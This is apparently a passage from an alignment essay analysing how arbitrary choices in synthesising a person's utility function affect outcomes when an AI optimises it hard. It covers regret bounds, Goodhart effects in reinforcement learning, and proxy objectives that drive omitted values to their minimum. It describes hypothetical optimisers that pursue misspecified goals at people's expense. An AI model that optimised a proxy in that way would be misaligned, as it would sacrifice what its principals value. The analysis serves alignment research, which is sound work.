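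This also casts doubt on Armstrong's concession that worlds built for slightly different mixes of total and average utilitarianism would be very bad by each other's standards. If both theories score outcomes from 0 to 1, moving the mix by five percentage points changes no score by more than 0.05, so the regret is at most 0.1. He can be right only if one theory's scores are far larger than the other's, which could happen because total well-being grows with the population, unlike average well-being. If total utilitarianism's scores go up to a million, ε is about 50,000 and the bound is useless. So the danger in that example comes mostly from the normalisation, which is itself an arbitrary choice.

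### What counts as close

A small ε means little without a scale to compare it with. Skalse and colleagues give the example of multiplying a reward function R by a tiny positive number and by its negative. The two resulting functions can be made arbitrarily close, yet they rank everything in opposite orders. The 2ε bound still holds, but 2ε now covers the whole range from the best outcome to the worst. Skalse and colleagues therefore standardise the functions before measuring the distance between them. They prove that, in any given environment, a small distance then guarantees a small regret as a share of the full range. They also prove that the larger the distance, the more an agent can lose, as measured by one function, when it uses the other to choose between some pair of policies (ways for the agent to behave).

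Two utility functions can also assign very different values even when their written specifications are nearly identical. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research statement, points out that putting a minus sign in front of a specification changes about one bit and produces the worst possible optimised outcome. This edit is small as a change to the code, but it makes ε as large as it can be.

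The hardest condition to meet is closeness on *every* reachable outcome. Suppose u assigns 10 to outcome A and 9 to outcome B, while v assigns them 9.8 and 9.1. The functions differ by at most 0.2 and both rank A first, so maximising v loses nothing by u. Then a new technology makes a third outcome possible, in which software copies replace everyone. v uses an extension of the person's concept of "people" that includes the copies and assigns this outcome 50, while u uses one that excludes them and assigns it 0. An AI that maximises v now picks the copies and loses all 10 points by u. Neither function has changed, but the AI can now reach an outcome on which they differ widely.

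In the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant argues that Goodhart effects are about generalisation, not approximation, because an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere. The other offers a counterexample from when they were 20, when they decided to maximise the number of pages they read per day and ended up with lighter books that were faster to read. The example still fits the theorem well enough, because page count diverges from the value of reading on light books, which were ordinary and within reach from the start. The participants do agree that the dangerous case is a function that differs greatly from the original in some region, and that gains in capability open up regions nobody could have listed beforehand.

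The dialogue also mentions a loophole, which is that the approximation can be worse where both functions give very low scores. The proof shows why. Since v ranks B at least as high as A,

u(A) − u(B) ≤ [v(B) − u(B)] − [v(A) − u(A)].

Only the disagreements at A and B matter. Two admissible functions can disagree greatly about which of two famines is worse, and this causes no loss as long as neither ranks a famine first.

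### Flat directions, rival peaks and corners

The 2ε bound covers the worst case. If u has a smooth peak, it is possible to work out what a small change actually does. Let x measure some feature of the world, such as how much of the land is wilderness, with x = 0 at the level that u ranks highest. Near a smooth peak, u looks like

u(x) = −a·x²/2

where a is the curvature, or how sharply the score falls away on either side. Suppose an arbitrary choice adds a bonus of ε for each unit of x. (Here ε is the slope of the bonus, not the largest gap between the functions.) The AI now maximises ε·x − a·x²/2. The slope of this is ε − a·x, which is zero at x = ε/a. At that point u has fallen by

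a·(ε/a)²/2 = ε²/(2a).

With ε = 0.1 the results look like this.

| Curvature a | Shift of the best outcome | Loss by u |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 5 |

At a sharp peak the loss is small, and halving ε cuts it to a quarter. At a broad peak the same bonus moves the AI a thousand times as far and causes a thousand times the loss. The AI moves farther because the bonus determines how strongly it is pushed, and where u falls slowly, it can go a long way before a further step would lose more u than the bonus adds. This extra distance more than offsets the smaller loss that any given movement causes at a broad peak.

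The loss also depends on how far the AI can move. Suppose it can't get past x = 10. With a = 0.001, it stops there and the loss is 0.05. If it later becomes able to reach 100, the loss rises to 5. In general, for an AI that can move a distance L, the loss is largest when the curvature is ε/L. That loss is ε·L/2, so it grows in proportion to L. A person who cares slightly about x therefore loses the most. Someone who doesn't care about x loses nothing, and someone who cares a lot loses little because the AI's best outcome stays near the peak.

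A real synthesis involves many features at once. If they don't interact, the losses add up, so a thousand arbitrary choices that each cause a loss of 0.005 cause a total loss of 5. Armstrong's "many degrees of freedom" could therefore do damage that nobody would find by varying one of them at a time.

*Formalizing the fragility of values* uses a case like this to argue that small changes usually have small effects. If the values are represented by something like a convex loss function (a bowl whose bottom the AI tries to reach), a slight change in the parameters moves the bottom only slightly. This is true if the bowl curves enough. But the last row of the table is also a bowl, and if a bowl's bottom is completely flat, an arbitrarily small push can move the AI from one side to the other. *Formalizing the fragility of values* concludes more cautiously that a non-trivial fraction of the approximate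 values that could end up in an AI would probably lead to catastrophe and a non-trivial fraction to something good, and that much of the work of telling them apart is purely mathematical.

Some flat directions are harmless. A participant in the dialogue says that if an AI decided people were better off as emulations, running on computers instead of brains, that would probably be fine, because what someone is made of doesn't affect the value of their having fun. The same participant would be horrified if the AI produced things that went through the motions of having fun with nobody there to enjoy it. A synthesised function might be flat in both directions. That would be correct in the first case, but in the second the function would be missing something that matters enormously, and nobody could tell the two cases apart from its shape alone.

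The calculation also assumes a single peak. Suppose u assigns 100 to a quiet, Earth-bound civilisation, 99.9 to one spread across the stars, and much lower scores to everything in between. A choice that adds 0.2 to the second score moves the best outcome from the first civilisation to the very different second one, however sharp both peaks are. The new outcome is only 0.1 points worse by u, but it can be much worse by some people's values or by another admissible function. If one of these scores the two civilisations at 90 and 20, the new outcome is 70 points worse by that measure.

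The best outcome is often at a corner, where the AI has gone as far as it can, rather than at a smooth peak. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why in simple environments with a finite number of states and actions. Each policy corresponds to a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible lists form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a linear function on this solid, so some corner always has the highest score. If the reward function tilts slightly, the same corner usually stays best, but past a critical angle the best policy jumps to another corner.

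Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped ones. In each, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended in increasing amounts of the other to make a series of stand-ins. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimising a stand-in harder at first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The agent improves by both measures until it hits a face of the solid, and from there, improving the stand-in further can lower the true reward. This happened less often with stand-ins at a smaller angle to the true reward. The 19.3% figure counts drops of any size, and random rewards in a grid world are a poor model of anyone's values, so we can't infer much from it about how much harm to expect. It does suggest that the geometry that causes these drops isn't rare.

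The five futures from the q example behave like corners. The AI picks the balanced future for every weight between 37.5% and 62.5%, so choosing 45% rather than 55% makes no difference to the outcome. Just below 37.5%, it switches to the comfortable future, and preference satisfaction drops from 80 to 50.

### A fixed budget

*Very different very adequate outcomes*, the post in which Armstrong proposes weights from 5% to 95%, does not specify how quickly pleasure and preference satisfaction grow as the AI puts more resources into them. These growth rates matter a great deal. Suppose the AI has a fixed budget of 1, which could represent all the matter and energy it can ever use. It devotes a share x to satisfying people's preferences and 1 − x to their pleasure.

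With **linear returns**, every unit of budget does as much good as the last, so

U(q) = q·x + (1 − q)·(1 − x).

A unit spent on preferences adds q to the utility and a unit spent on pleasure adds 1 − q, so the AI spends everything on whichever has the larger weight. Preferences get nothing at q = 0.49 and the entire budget at q = 0.51.

With **logarithmic returns**, each doubling of the resources adds the same amount of value:

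U(q) = q·ln x + (1 − q)·ln(1 − x).

The best split makes the last unit equally useful on both sides, so q/x = (1 − q)/(1 − x). This gives x = q, so each side's share equals its weight. Raising q from 0.49 to 0.51 now moves 2% of the budget.

**Square-root returns** lie between these two. Quadrupling the resources doubles the value, and the same reasoning gives

x = q²/(q² + (1 − q)²).

At q = 0.49, preferences get 48% of the budget, so when q is near one half the result is close to the logarithmic one. At q = 0.05, they get 0.0025/0.905, or about 0.3%. A designer who chose 0.05 as a modest but real weight might be surprised that the share is so small.

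The same formula covers all three cases. If the value of a share x is x to the power p, the ratio of the two shares is the ratio of their weights raised to the power 1/(1 − p). That exponent is 2 for square roots and 1 for logarithms, the limiting case as p goes to zero. With p = 0.9, where returns still diminish, the exponent is 10, and at q = 5% preferences get about one part in six trillion. *Concave and convex altruism* makes the familiar point that a funder with two causes, each with the same concave (diminishing) returns, does better by giving both the same amount than by favouring one. That holds when the weights are equal, but when they are unequal and returns diminish only mildly, the AI can still give almost everything to the side with more weight.

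The shares show how far the outcome moves, but not how bad the move is. When the AI uses somebody else's weight, one way to measure a person's regret is the largest fraction of the budget they could give up to have it use their own weight instead, without ending up worse off.

| Returns | Preferences' share at 5% | Share at 49% | Share at 51% | Loss if the AI uses 51% and the person's weight is 49% | Loss if the AI uses 5% and the person's weight is 95% |
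|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.9% | 94.7% |
| Square-root | 0.3% | 48% | 52% | 0.2% | 98.9% |
| Logarithmic | 5% | 49% | 51% | 0.1% | 92.9% |

In the linear case, moving the weight from 49% to 51% switches the entire budget from one option to the other, but a person whose true weight is 49% loses the equivalent of only 3.9% of the budget if 51% is used instead. The 2ε bound again limits the loss. The change would matter much more to somebody who cares only about their own choices, since they go from having the whole budget to having none of it.

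The last column supports Armstrong less. Diminishing returns make small changes in q nearly harmless, but they barely reduce the regret across his full range. Even with logarithmic returns, a person who would have chosen 95% loses the equivalent of 92.9% of the universe's resources if the AI uses 5%. He could reply that 5% of everything an AI might ever reach is still far more than people have today, so nobody would call the result a disaster. That may well be true, but it depends on value levelling off at a ceiling, and none of these three functions has one.

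### Rounded and flat boundaries

A diagram gives the same results without budgets. Each possible future is a point, with preference satisfaction on the horizontal axis and pleasure on the vertical one. The points that can't improve on one axis without getting worse on the other form the Pareto boundary. Futures with the same value of U(q) lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, and the slope depends on q. To maximise U(q), the AI chooses a future on the outermost line that still touches the boundary.

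If the boundary is rounded, like the quarter circle that square-root returns give, tilting the line a little moves the point of contact a little. If the boundary is straight, as with linear returns, the line touches it at one end or the other, except at the single weight where the line lies along the whole boundary. If the boundary has a sharp outward corner, the line can tilt a lot and still touch the same point, which is why the balanced future remains the best outcome for every weight from 37.5% to 62.5%.

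A boundary can also bend inwards. Suppose the options are 100 points of pleasure and no preference satisfaction, the reverse, or a compromise with 40 of each. The compromise scores 40 whatever the weight q is, and one of the extremes always scores at least 50. So no q leads to the compromise, even though many people would choose it. A moderate weight leads to a moderate outcome only if the boundary bulges outwards in the middle, which is a fact about the world that can't be learned from the person's preferences.

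Values that compete for resources can at least share them. If preferences lose the contest for the budget, they get nothing from it, but nobody spends the budget on frustrating them. Directly opposed values are worse. Let one be V and the other −V. Then

U(q) = q·V − (1 − q)·V = (2q − 1)·V.

The AI makes V as high as possible at q = 0.51 and as low as possible at q = 0.49. This shift of two percentage points has the same effect as the minus sign in *Formalizing the fragility of values*. At q = 0.5, U is zero everywhere, so the AI has no reason to prefer any action over another.

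Few people hold exactly opposite values, but someone may be drawn both to filling the universe with flourishing lives and to negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering is all that matters. Suppose each new life adds 1 by the first view and, because every life contains some suffering, subtracts s by the second. If the first view has weight q and the second has weight 1 − q, then n lives score n·(q − (1 − q)·s). If the bracket is positive, the AI creates as many lives as it can. If it is negative, the AI creates none and has a reason to end those that exist. The switch comes at q = 50% if s is 1, and at 95% if s is 19. No weight makes the AI settle on a moderate number of lives, and the outcome is much worse by the losing view's standard than if nobody had built the AI.

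One could soften this by giving each view its own diminishing returns, so that the millionth life adds less than the first, or the millionth case of suffering counts for more. The best number could then be in the middle. But someone would have to choose how fast each return diminishes, and the person may have no opinion about that either.

### When the tie-break becomes the goal

The extreme case of a flat direction is a region in which u gives every outcome the same score. For example, the person may care about everything that happens to people and animals but have no preferences about galaxies where nobody lives. An AI that can rearrange those galaxies still has to choose what to do with them, even if it leaves them alone, so its designers add a tie-breaking rule. A natural rule would be to prefer the simpler of two equally good outcomes, meaning the one with the shorter description.

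The combined function is u + δ·t, where t is simplicity and δ is tiny. A tiny δ has little effect where t competes with u, because the AI will hardly ever give up any u for t. But where u is constant, raising t sacrifices no u, so the AI makes t as high as it can whether δ is a tenth or a billionth. It would turn the empty galaxies into whatever has the shortest description, perhaps endless copies of one pattern or nothing at all. The designers meant the rule to settle a few ties, but it becomes the entire objective over most of the universe, and the AI pursues it there with the same power that it applies to human welfare elsewhere.

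This does not lower u, which is correct if the person is truly indifferent. But if u is flat because the synthesis missed something, maximising u does nothing to protect what was missed. Skalse and colleagues have to handle this case separately in one of their proofs. If a reward function gives every policy the same value, every policy is optimal under it, and the loss measured by another reward function can be as large as the difference between that function's best and worst values.

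Where ties cover a large region, choosing among the tied outcomes at random seems safer than choosing by a score. Suppose a million tied outcomes vary in simplicity along a bell curve. A random draw will probably land near the middle, while a rule that favours simplicity picks the simplest of the million, nearly five standard deviations above the average, along with whatever other features tend to accompany extreme simplicity. A random draw still involves an arbitrary choice, because its result depends on what counts as one outcome. If every arrangement of atoms counts separately, almost every draw will be a cloud of disordered gas, but if each kind of civilisation counts once, the gas is only one entry among many and is unlikely to be drawn.

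A participant in the dialogue on human ratings tells a story in which Alice, unsure what she wants, asks for a "flurgle", which may mean a chair, a petunia or a volcano, and Bob hands her a petunia. The story is meant to show that not knowing which of several things you want is different from being happy with any of them. Armstrong could answer that Bob hasn't made a mistake if the word has no settled meaning. That seems reasonable for one petunia, since Alice can keep it and decide later that she wanted a chair. But a strong optimiser that had settled on petunias might leave no room for a chair.

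## The fragility of value and which arbitrary choices it threatens

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known version of the fear that a strong optimiser would ruin the future by pursuing slightly wrong values. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. He thinks losing any one of several components of human value would leave the future worthless.

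Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition would find the best experience it can and replay it forever. Another mind, which wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't need them to be about anything, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. He also imagines a mind that makes real discoveries but puts no value on anyone experiencing them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible.

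None of these minds would correct itself, since by its own utility function it has made no mistake. Yudkowsky doesn't expect boredom to appear by itself either. A typical maximiser explores only while exploring is useful, then sticks with the best option it has found. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of how humans evolved. He adds that people who say they would welcome an alien future tend to imagine strange civilisations full of curious, conscious beings, which already reflect the values these people claim to do without.

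Yudkowsky's examples are thought experiments, and one reader wasn't persuaded even by the one about boredom. Another thought "fragile" was the wrong word. If a tower stands on four big beams and falls when someone removes one, we learn how much each beam matters, but not much about how delicate the tower is. This seems right, and it matters for preference synthesis because Yudkowsky's examples all remove a whole value, while two admissible utility functions usually contain the same values and differ in how they weigh or define them.

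Another objection is that people differ, so a weighted sum of everyone's morality could still produce a future that some of them would find horrifying, even if it were better than a galaxy of paperclips. One reply was that the horror wouldn't last long, and that no human brain is competent to judge an entire future. That reply proves too much, since it would excuse almost anything people could get used to.

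### Whether small errors stay small

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, doubts that we would lose everything we value if an AI's values were slightly wrong. She compares values to faces. Someone describing a face in writing might forget the nostrils, but a machine-learning system's imperfect impression of a face usually still looks very much like one. If an AI learned human values in a similar way, its errors might also be minor. She also questions the assumption that the AI takes over quickly and keeps its first values forever. If people can go on correcting it, the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than its influence grows.

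The most popular reply was that nobody knows how to measure "slightly". Two descriptions of a good life that seem almost identical to a person may be far apart in the AI's representation of the world, and descriptions that seem very different may be close together. One of Grace's defenders answered that machine learning is good at finding the right measure of similarity. The critic objected that a system can predict images very well without grouping them as people do, and that we couldn't check whether it had the human concept.

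Another participant proposed finding the picture that an image classifier rates as most cat-like and checking whether it looks like a cat. If it does, an AI's idea of a perfect utopia might look good to people too. But the same participant also quoted a finding that when researchers adjust an image to maximise the response of a network's neurons, they tend to get noise and nonsensical patterns. Grace's comparison is decent evidence about a learned model's typical errors, but a strong optimiser doesn't pick a typical outcome.

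A later review argued that people were debating different claims. Fragility is a kind of sensitivity, so it depends on what changes and on what happens afterwards. One claim is that maximising a written-down utility function that is slightly wrong will produce a worthless result. Yudkowsky's original claim is that the future needs *something* connected to human values to steer it, because a decent world takes resources that agents with most other goals would use differently. His claim could be true even if the first is false. For instance, an AI with a flawed picture of human values might still ask permission before doing anything irreversible, which would leave people in control.

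Armstrong's synthesis takes its content from the person's own preferences, so its result inherits human values whether the weight on preferences is 5% or 95%. The threat to the synthesis comes from the claim about giving a maximiser a slightly different function.

### Fragility within one person

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents' values differ slightly after reflection, a future optimised intensely for one will be nearly worthless to the other. He separates this from the claim that people who start out with slightly different values will still differ after reflection. Fragility would do little harm if everyone eventually reached the same values, and even people whose values still differed might be happy with each other's ideal futures if value weren't fragile.

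Preference synthesis can't rely on convergence, because Armstrong doesn't want to wait until people's views become consistent, and different arbitrary choices generally produce different functions. His hope therefore depends on each admissible function's ideal future being good by the others' standards.

Carlsmith points out that the theoretical argument for fragility would apply between two humans as well as between humans and AI, so each human would have reason to dread the other's utopia. By the same reasoning, it would apply between two admissible functions for a single person. One could take this as a warning about arbitrary choices or as a sign that the general thesis is too strong. Everyday experience doesn't settle which, because although people with different values often get along well enough, none of them can optimise the world very hard.

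Carlsmith thinks the amount of optimisation matters most when the values are similar. A paperclip maximiser is a poor example, because its values are so unlike ours that even mild pursuit of them gives people nothing. His examples of similar values include total and average utilitarianism, and pleasure and preference satisfaction, the pairs that Armstrong mixes. When options are limited, pursuing one value in such a pair usually serves the other too. With a wider search, that can stop being true, though Carlsmith leaves open how wide the search has to be.

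There are also exceptions. An AI that makes as many paperclips as possible fully satisfies another that wants at least one paperclip, though not the other way round. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would find little wrong with a universe of staples or bare rock. An agent that gives even slight weight to another's values may promote those too, especially if its own goals need few resources.

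He also remarks that if a set of values contains contradictions, it may be unclear what optimising it very hard would mean. Preference synthesis removes that obstacle by giving an AI a single function to maximise. This makes a person's values suitable for strong optimisation, which is when arbitrary choices matter most.

### How narrow the target is

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how many of the futures in which we survive would be close to the best, if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best. They score extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve at 1. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5, which means it is better than a 50-50 gamble between extinction and that best future.

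One of their models treats value as a product of independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average future scores only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them scores 0.48. A very low score on one factor cancels high scores on the rest, much as severe chronic pain can spoil a life that is otherwise going well.

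Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument also covers linear views, on which value grows in proportion to resources. On these views, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A near-best future would also have to put its resources to almost exactly the right use, since they expect the best uses to be far better than nearly all the others. Because each parcel of resources counts separately, the best future repeats the most efficient arrangement as many times as possible. This is uncomfortably close to Yudkowsky's example of a future without boredom, although the arrangement could be a whole planet with a long history, so it needn't be monotonous inside. Whether such repetition is ideal or worthless depends on how much diversity matters across the universe, which most people have probably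 never had to decide.

A ceiling on value helps less than one might expect. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is again roughly proportional to resources. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose a view adds them up separately, with equal limits on each, and one happy solar system gets halfway to the upper limit. Then one solar system's worth of misery gets halfway to the lower limit, and a civilisation spread across every reachable star would fail to be mostly great if it contained that much misery.

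Views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling are easier to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill find them odd because such views imply that if a million good galaxies exactly balance a million bad ones, adding a single good solar system makes the whole future mostly great.

The numbers above measure regret and are little help in judging whether a future would be a disaster. A reply in the online *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* argues that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might have only a tiny fraction of that value. Armstrong could accept all of these numbers and still consider such a future adequate.

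A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit, either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to the essay, notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. But an AI needs to know which target to aim for, and different admissible functions have different targets, so hitting one may mean missing another.

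### Leaving a value out

These arguments apply more strongly to some arbitrary choices than to others. Some choices omit a value, some change the weights of the included values, and some decide how a concept applies to unfamiliar cases. The argument from fragility is strongest for omission. A synthesis can omit a value because its questions never covered it or because designers dismissed it as a bias. A meta-preference can also eliminate values, as when the sorting robot stopped caring about anything on the conveyor belt.

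*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only J of them, where J < L. The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute of the state s. The robot's goal is a proxy for U that rises with each of those J attributes and does not depend on the others. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so once C(s) = 0, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot raises the proxy's value step by step until it is arbitrarily close to the highest attainable value.

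Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so the highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16, and maximises only revenue and engagement. If it raises those two together while the other two fall together, utility first climbs to 20, so anyone checking during this stage would see steady improvement. Utility then drops to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at zero.

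If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal must be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something in its goal, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the stronger result that, for any level of utility u, however low, the person ends up at or below u if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof starts from the state that the robot scores highest among all possible states that give the person at least u. By sacrificing more of the omitted attribute, the robot can reach a state that it scores higher still. Any such state must leave the person below u, or the first state would not have been the highest-scoring one. This guarantee holds if and only if, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form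 a compact set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can go to infinity in either direction while the person stays at least that well off.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the omitted attribute doesn't compete with the others for resources, the robot has no reason to reduce it. If its floor isn't very low, the damage is limited, as in the content example, where the designers keep 14.1 out of 20. The result also requires the robot to keep optimising a fixed goal indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if they update the goal over time or give the robot one that refers to the full state of the world.

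Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask more broadly how many bits of information about the designer's preferences an AI's goal would need to contain. They compare two robots that have no such information. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two robots' performance. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes performs catastrophically unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. Limiting the AI's capability by the right amount avoids this and still produces something valuable.

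This would cover many errors besides omission, but it assumes a true reward function that already assigns a number to every outcome. Where a person's preferences leave a question open, there are no bits of information for the designer to supply. So we can't infer from the result whether settling such a question arbitrarily does harm.

### Changing the weights

The omission theorem doesn't apply to a synthesis that keeps every value and changes only the weights. Its proof relies on the robot being able to sacrifice an omitted attribute without lowering its own score. If the attribute has a positive weight, sacrificing it lowers the score, and the robot stops once the loss outweighs the gain.

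The table shows this for the content example. The designers give all four attributes equal weight. The robot also counts all four, but it gives revenue and engagement a weight of 1 and diversity and well-being less. In the middle column, value is the sum of the four attributes. In the right-hand column, it is their product, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, and the robot's weights are exponents.

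| Weight of diversity and well-being | Value kept if attributes add up | Value kept if attributes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 71% | 4% |
| 0 | 71% | 0% |

Halving the weights reduces the value by 5% or 11%, whereas a weight of zero removes all of it in the right-hand column. A moderate reweighting is therefore much safer than an omission, but a weight of a hundredth is nearly as bad as zero. With linear returns or directly opposed values, as in the earlier examples, even a moderate reweighting can amount to an omission.

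Weights can become extreme without anyone intending it. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their belief equally among three versions of utilitarianism, one with no limits on value and two with a ceiling. An obvious way to combine them is to score extinction 0 and the best feasible future 1 on each view, then average the scores. A happy civilisation confined to our solar system might then score 0.0001 on the unlimited view and 0.8 on each of the others, which averages to about 0.53.

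But around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unlimited view, this makes the best future more than a billion times better. Because that future's score stays at 1, the score of everything of a known size has to shrink to less than a billionth of what it was. The unlimited view would lose almost all its influence over ordinary choices because of a discovery about galaxies, and Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd. Armstrong's normalisation rule also fixes the score of the best outcome, so it seems open to the same objection.

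The choice of scale can also reverse a decision. In one comparison, a safe option has a 90% chance of the solar-system civilisation and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction, while an ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Scaling by the gap between extinction and the best future strongly favours the safe option, but matching the views pair by pair, according to what each pair seems to agree on, strongly favours the ambitious one.

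### Extending a concept

A future can lack something we value even if the list of values includes it. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that feels as if it has made discoveries but has made none. The mind may not value real discovery, or it may value discovery but apply the word to anything that feels like one. The outcome is the same, but in the second case someone checking the list would find nothing wrong.

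Who counts as a person is a more practical example. Moorhouse and MacAskill think digital beings may one day vastly outnumber biological ones. As with the software copies, one admissible function may count them as people while another doesn't. Judged by the first, the second omits an attribute, so an AI that maximises the second will sacrifice digital welfare whenever this frees up resources for something else. Digital welfare may have a very low floor, because digital beings might be able to suffer in enormous numbers. The omission theorem fits this case better than it fits the content example, where nothing can fall below zero.

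Extending the concept too far can also lose value. Suppose the AI counts programs with no experiences as "people". In the version of the content example where attributes multiply, adding a fifth, worthless attribute with equal weight leaves the four real ones with 64% of their best value, while omitting a real one leaves nothing. This gives Armstrong a better reason to keep doubtful preferences than his analogy with the price of bread, but it depends on diminishing returns. With linear returns, if these programs are the "people" that take the fewest resources to make, the AI devotes all its resources to them.

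The meaning of well-being raises the same problem. Some philosophers identify it with good experiences and others with getting what one wants. A third group also counts goods such as knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that these theories mostly lead to the same advice today, since money, health and education help people on all three. But a more advanced civilisation could create beings who live in constant bliss without knowledge or friends, and the theories disagree about how good such lives would be. Someone who has only had to choose between ordinary human lives may never have needed to decide which theory they hold.

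Wei Dai worries more about people's ignorance of their own values in unfamiliar situations than about the fragility of value. He doubts that an AI can get around this by learning how people would want to think such questions through, because working out which kinds of deliberation are good enough is a large and difficult project. If a person has no view about digital beings, neither including them in "person" nor excluding them misrepresents that person's values, and the harm to those values is at most regret as measured by the function the designers didn't choose. But if digital beings can suffer, excluding them could harm them enormously, even if the person's preferences left the question open.

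## Goodhart effects among utility functions that agree on familiar cases

Two admissible utility functions can agree on every case a person has thought about and still disagree sharply about the outcome an AI picks. The search itself makes this more likely. Write the functions as

u1 = S + e1

u2 = S + e2

where S is the part that every admissible function shares, and e1 and e2 are what the arbitrary choices add. An outcome can score highly by u1 because S is high or because e1 is high. An AI looking for the highest u1 ends up with whichever combination is easiest to find.

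Suppose that S, e1 and e2 vary independently across the possible outcomes, each with a normal distribution that has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI picks an outcome that scores t by u1. S and e1 have the same distribution and add up to t, so each is t/2 on average. The search did not depend on e2, so e2 still averages 0. The expected score by u2 is therefore t/2.

If the arbitrary parts have a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, the expected score under u2 is t/(1 + σ²). With σ = 0.1 this is about 0.99t, so small arbitrary choices make almost no difference here, however hard the AI searches.

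With σ = 1, the outcome with the highest u1 among a million scores about 6.9 by u1 and, on average, 3.4 by u2. Among a trillion, the scores are about 10.1 and 5.0. A stronger search for u1 therefore also finds a better outcome by u2, but the regret grows from about 3.4 to 5.0, because searching for the highest u2 instead would have found outcomes scoring about 6.9 and 10.1 by u2.

The arbitrary parts may also be opposites, with one synthesis rewarding something that another penalises equally. Then e2 = −e1, and the expected score by u2 is t(1 − σ²)/(1 + σ²), which is zero at σ = 1 and 0.98t at σ = 0.1. In all these cases, the expected score by u2 is t times the correlation between the two functions.

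### Familiar and unfamiliar outcomes

A high correlation is less reassuring when the disagreement is concentrated in a few outcomes. Suppose the arbitrary parts have a standard deviation of only 0.1 in the 99% of outcomes that are familiar, but 3 in the other 1%, perhaps worlds full of software copies. S has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. The two functions then have a correlation of 0.91 across all outcomes, and anyone who tested them on familiar cases would find them nearly identical.

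| Score t by u1 | Chance that the outcome is unfamiliar | Expected score by u2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.95 |
| 3 | 15% | 2.57 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.12 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.52 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 1.00 |

A familiar outcome has to be about four standard deviations above average to score 4, while an unfamiliar one needs less than one and a half. Most outcomes that score that high are therefore unfamiliar, even though unfamiliar outcomes are rare overall. Somebody who watched the AI's score improve from 1 to 3 would see both functions rise together and have no warning of what happens at 4.

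### When the arbitrary part has a heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential decline. Suppose S is still normal, but the probability density of e1 falls off as 1/e1⁴ for large values. If the AI finds an outcome that scores 100 by u1, then e1 must be 100 if S is 0, or 99 if S is 1. But 99 is only about 4% more likely than 100, since (100/99)⁴ is about 1.04. We therefore learn very little about S from knowing that the total is 100.

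With a normal e1, a value of 9 is over 13,000 times as likely as a value of 10, so even at a total of 10, an outcome with a high S has a large advantage. With the heavy tail, 9 is only about 1.5 times as likely as 10. The expected S at a large total t is then roughly 4/t, or 0.4 at a total of 10 and 0.04 at a total of 100. As the total rises, the expected S falls back towards its average, and the expected score by u2 falls with it.

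If S has a heavy tail too, the result depends on which tail is heavier. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online post that models optimisation as selection for a value plus an error, describes the case of equally heavy tails, in which the chosen outcome is equally likely to be almost entirely value or almost entirely error. Here, the expected score by u2 is still t/2, but the actual score is equally likely to be nearly t or nearly zero.

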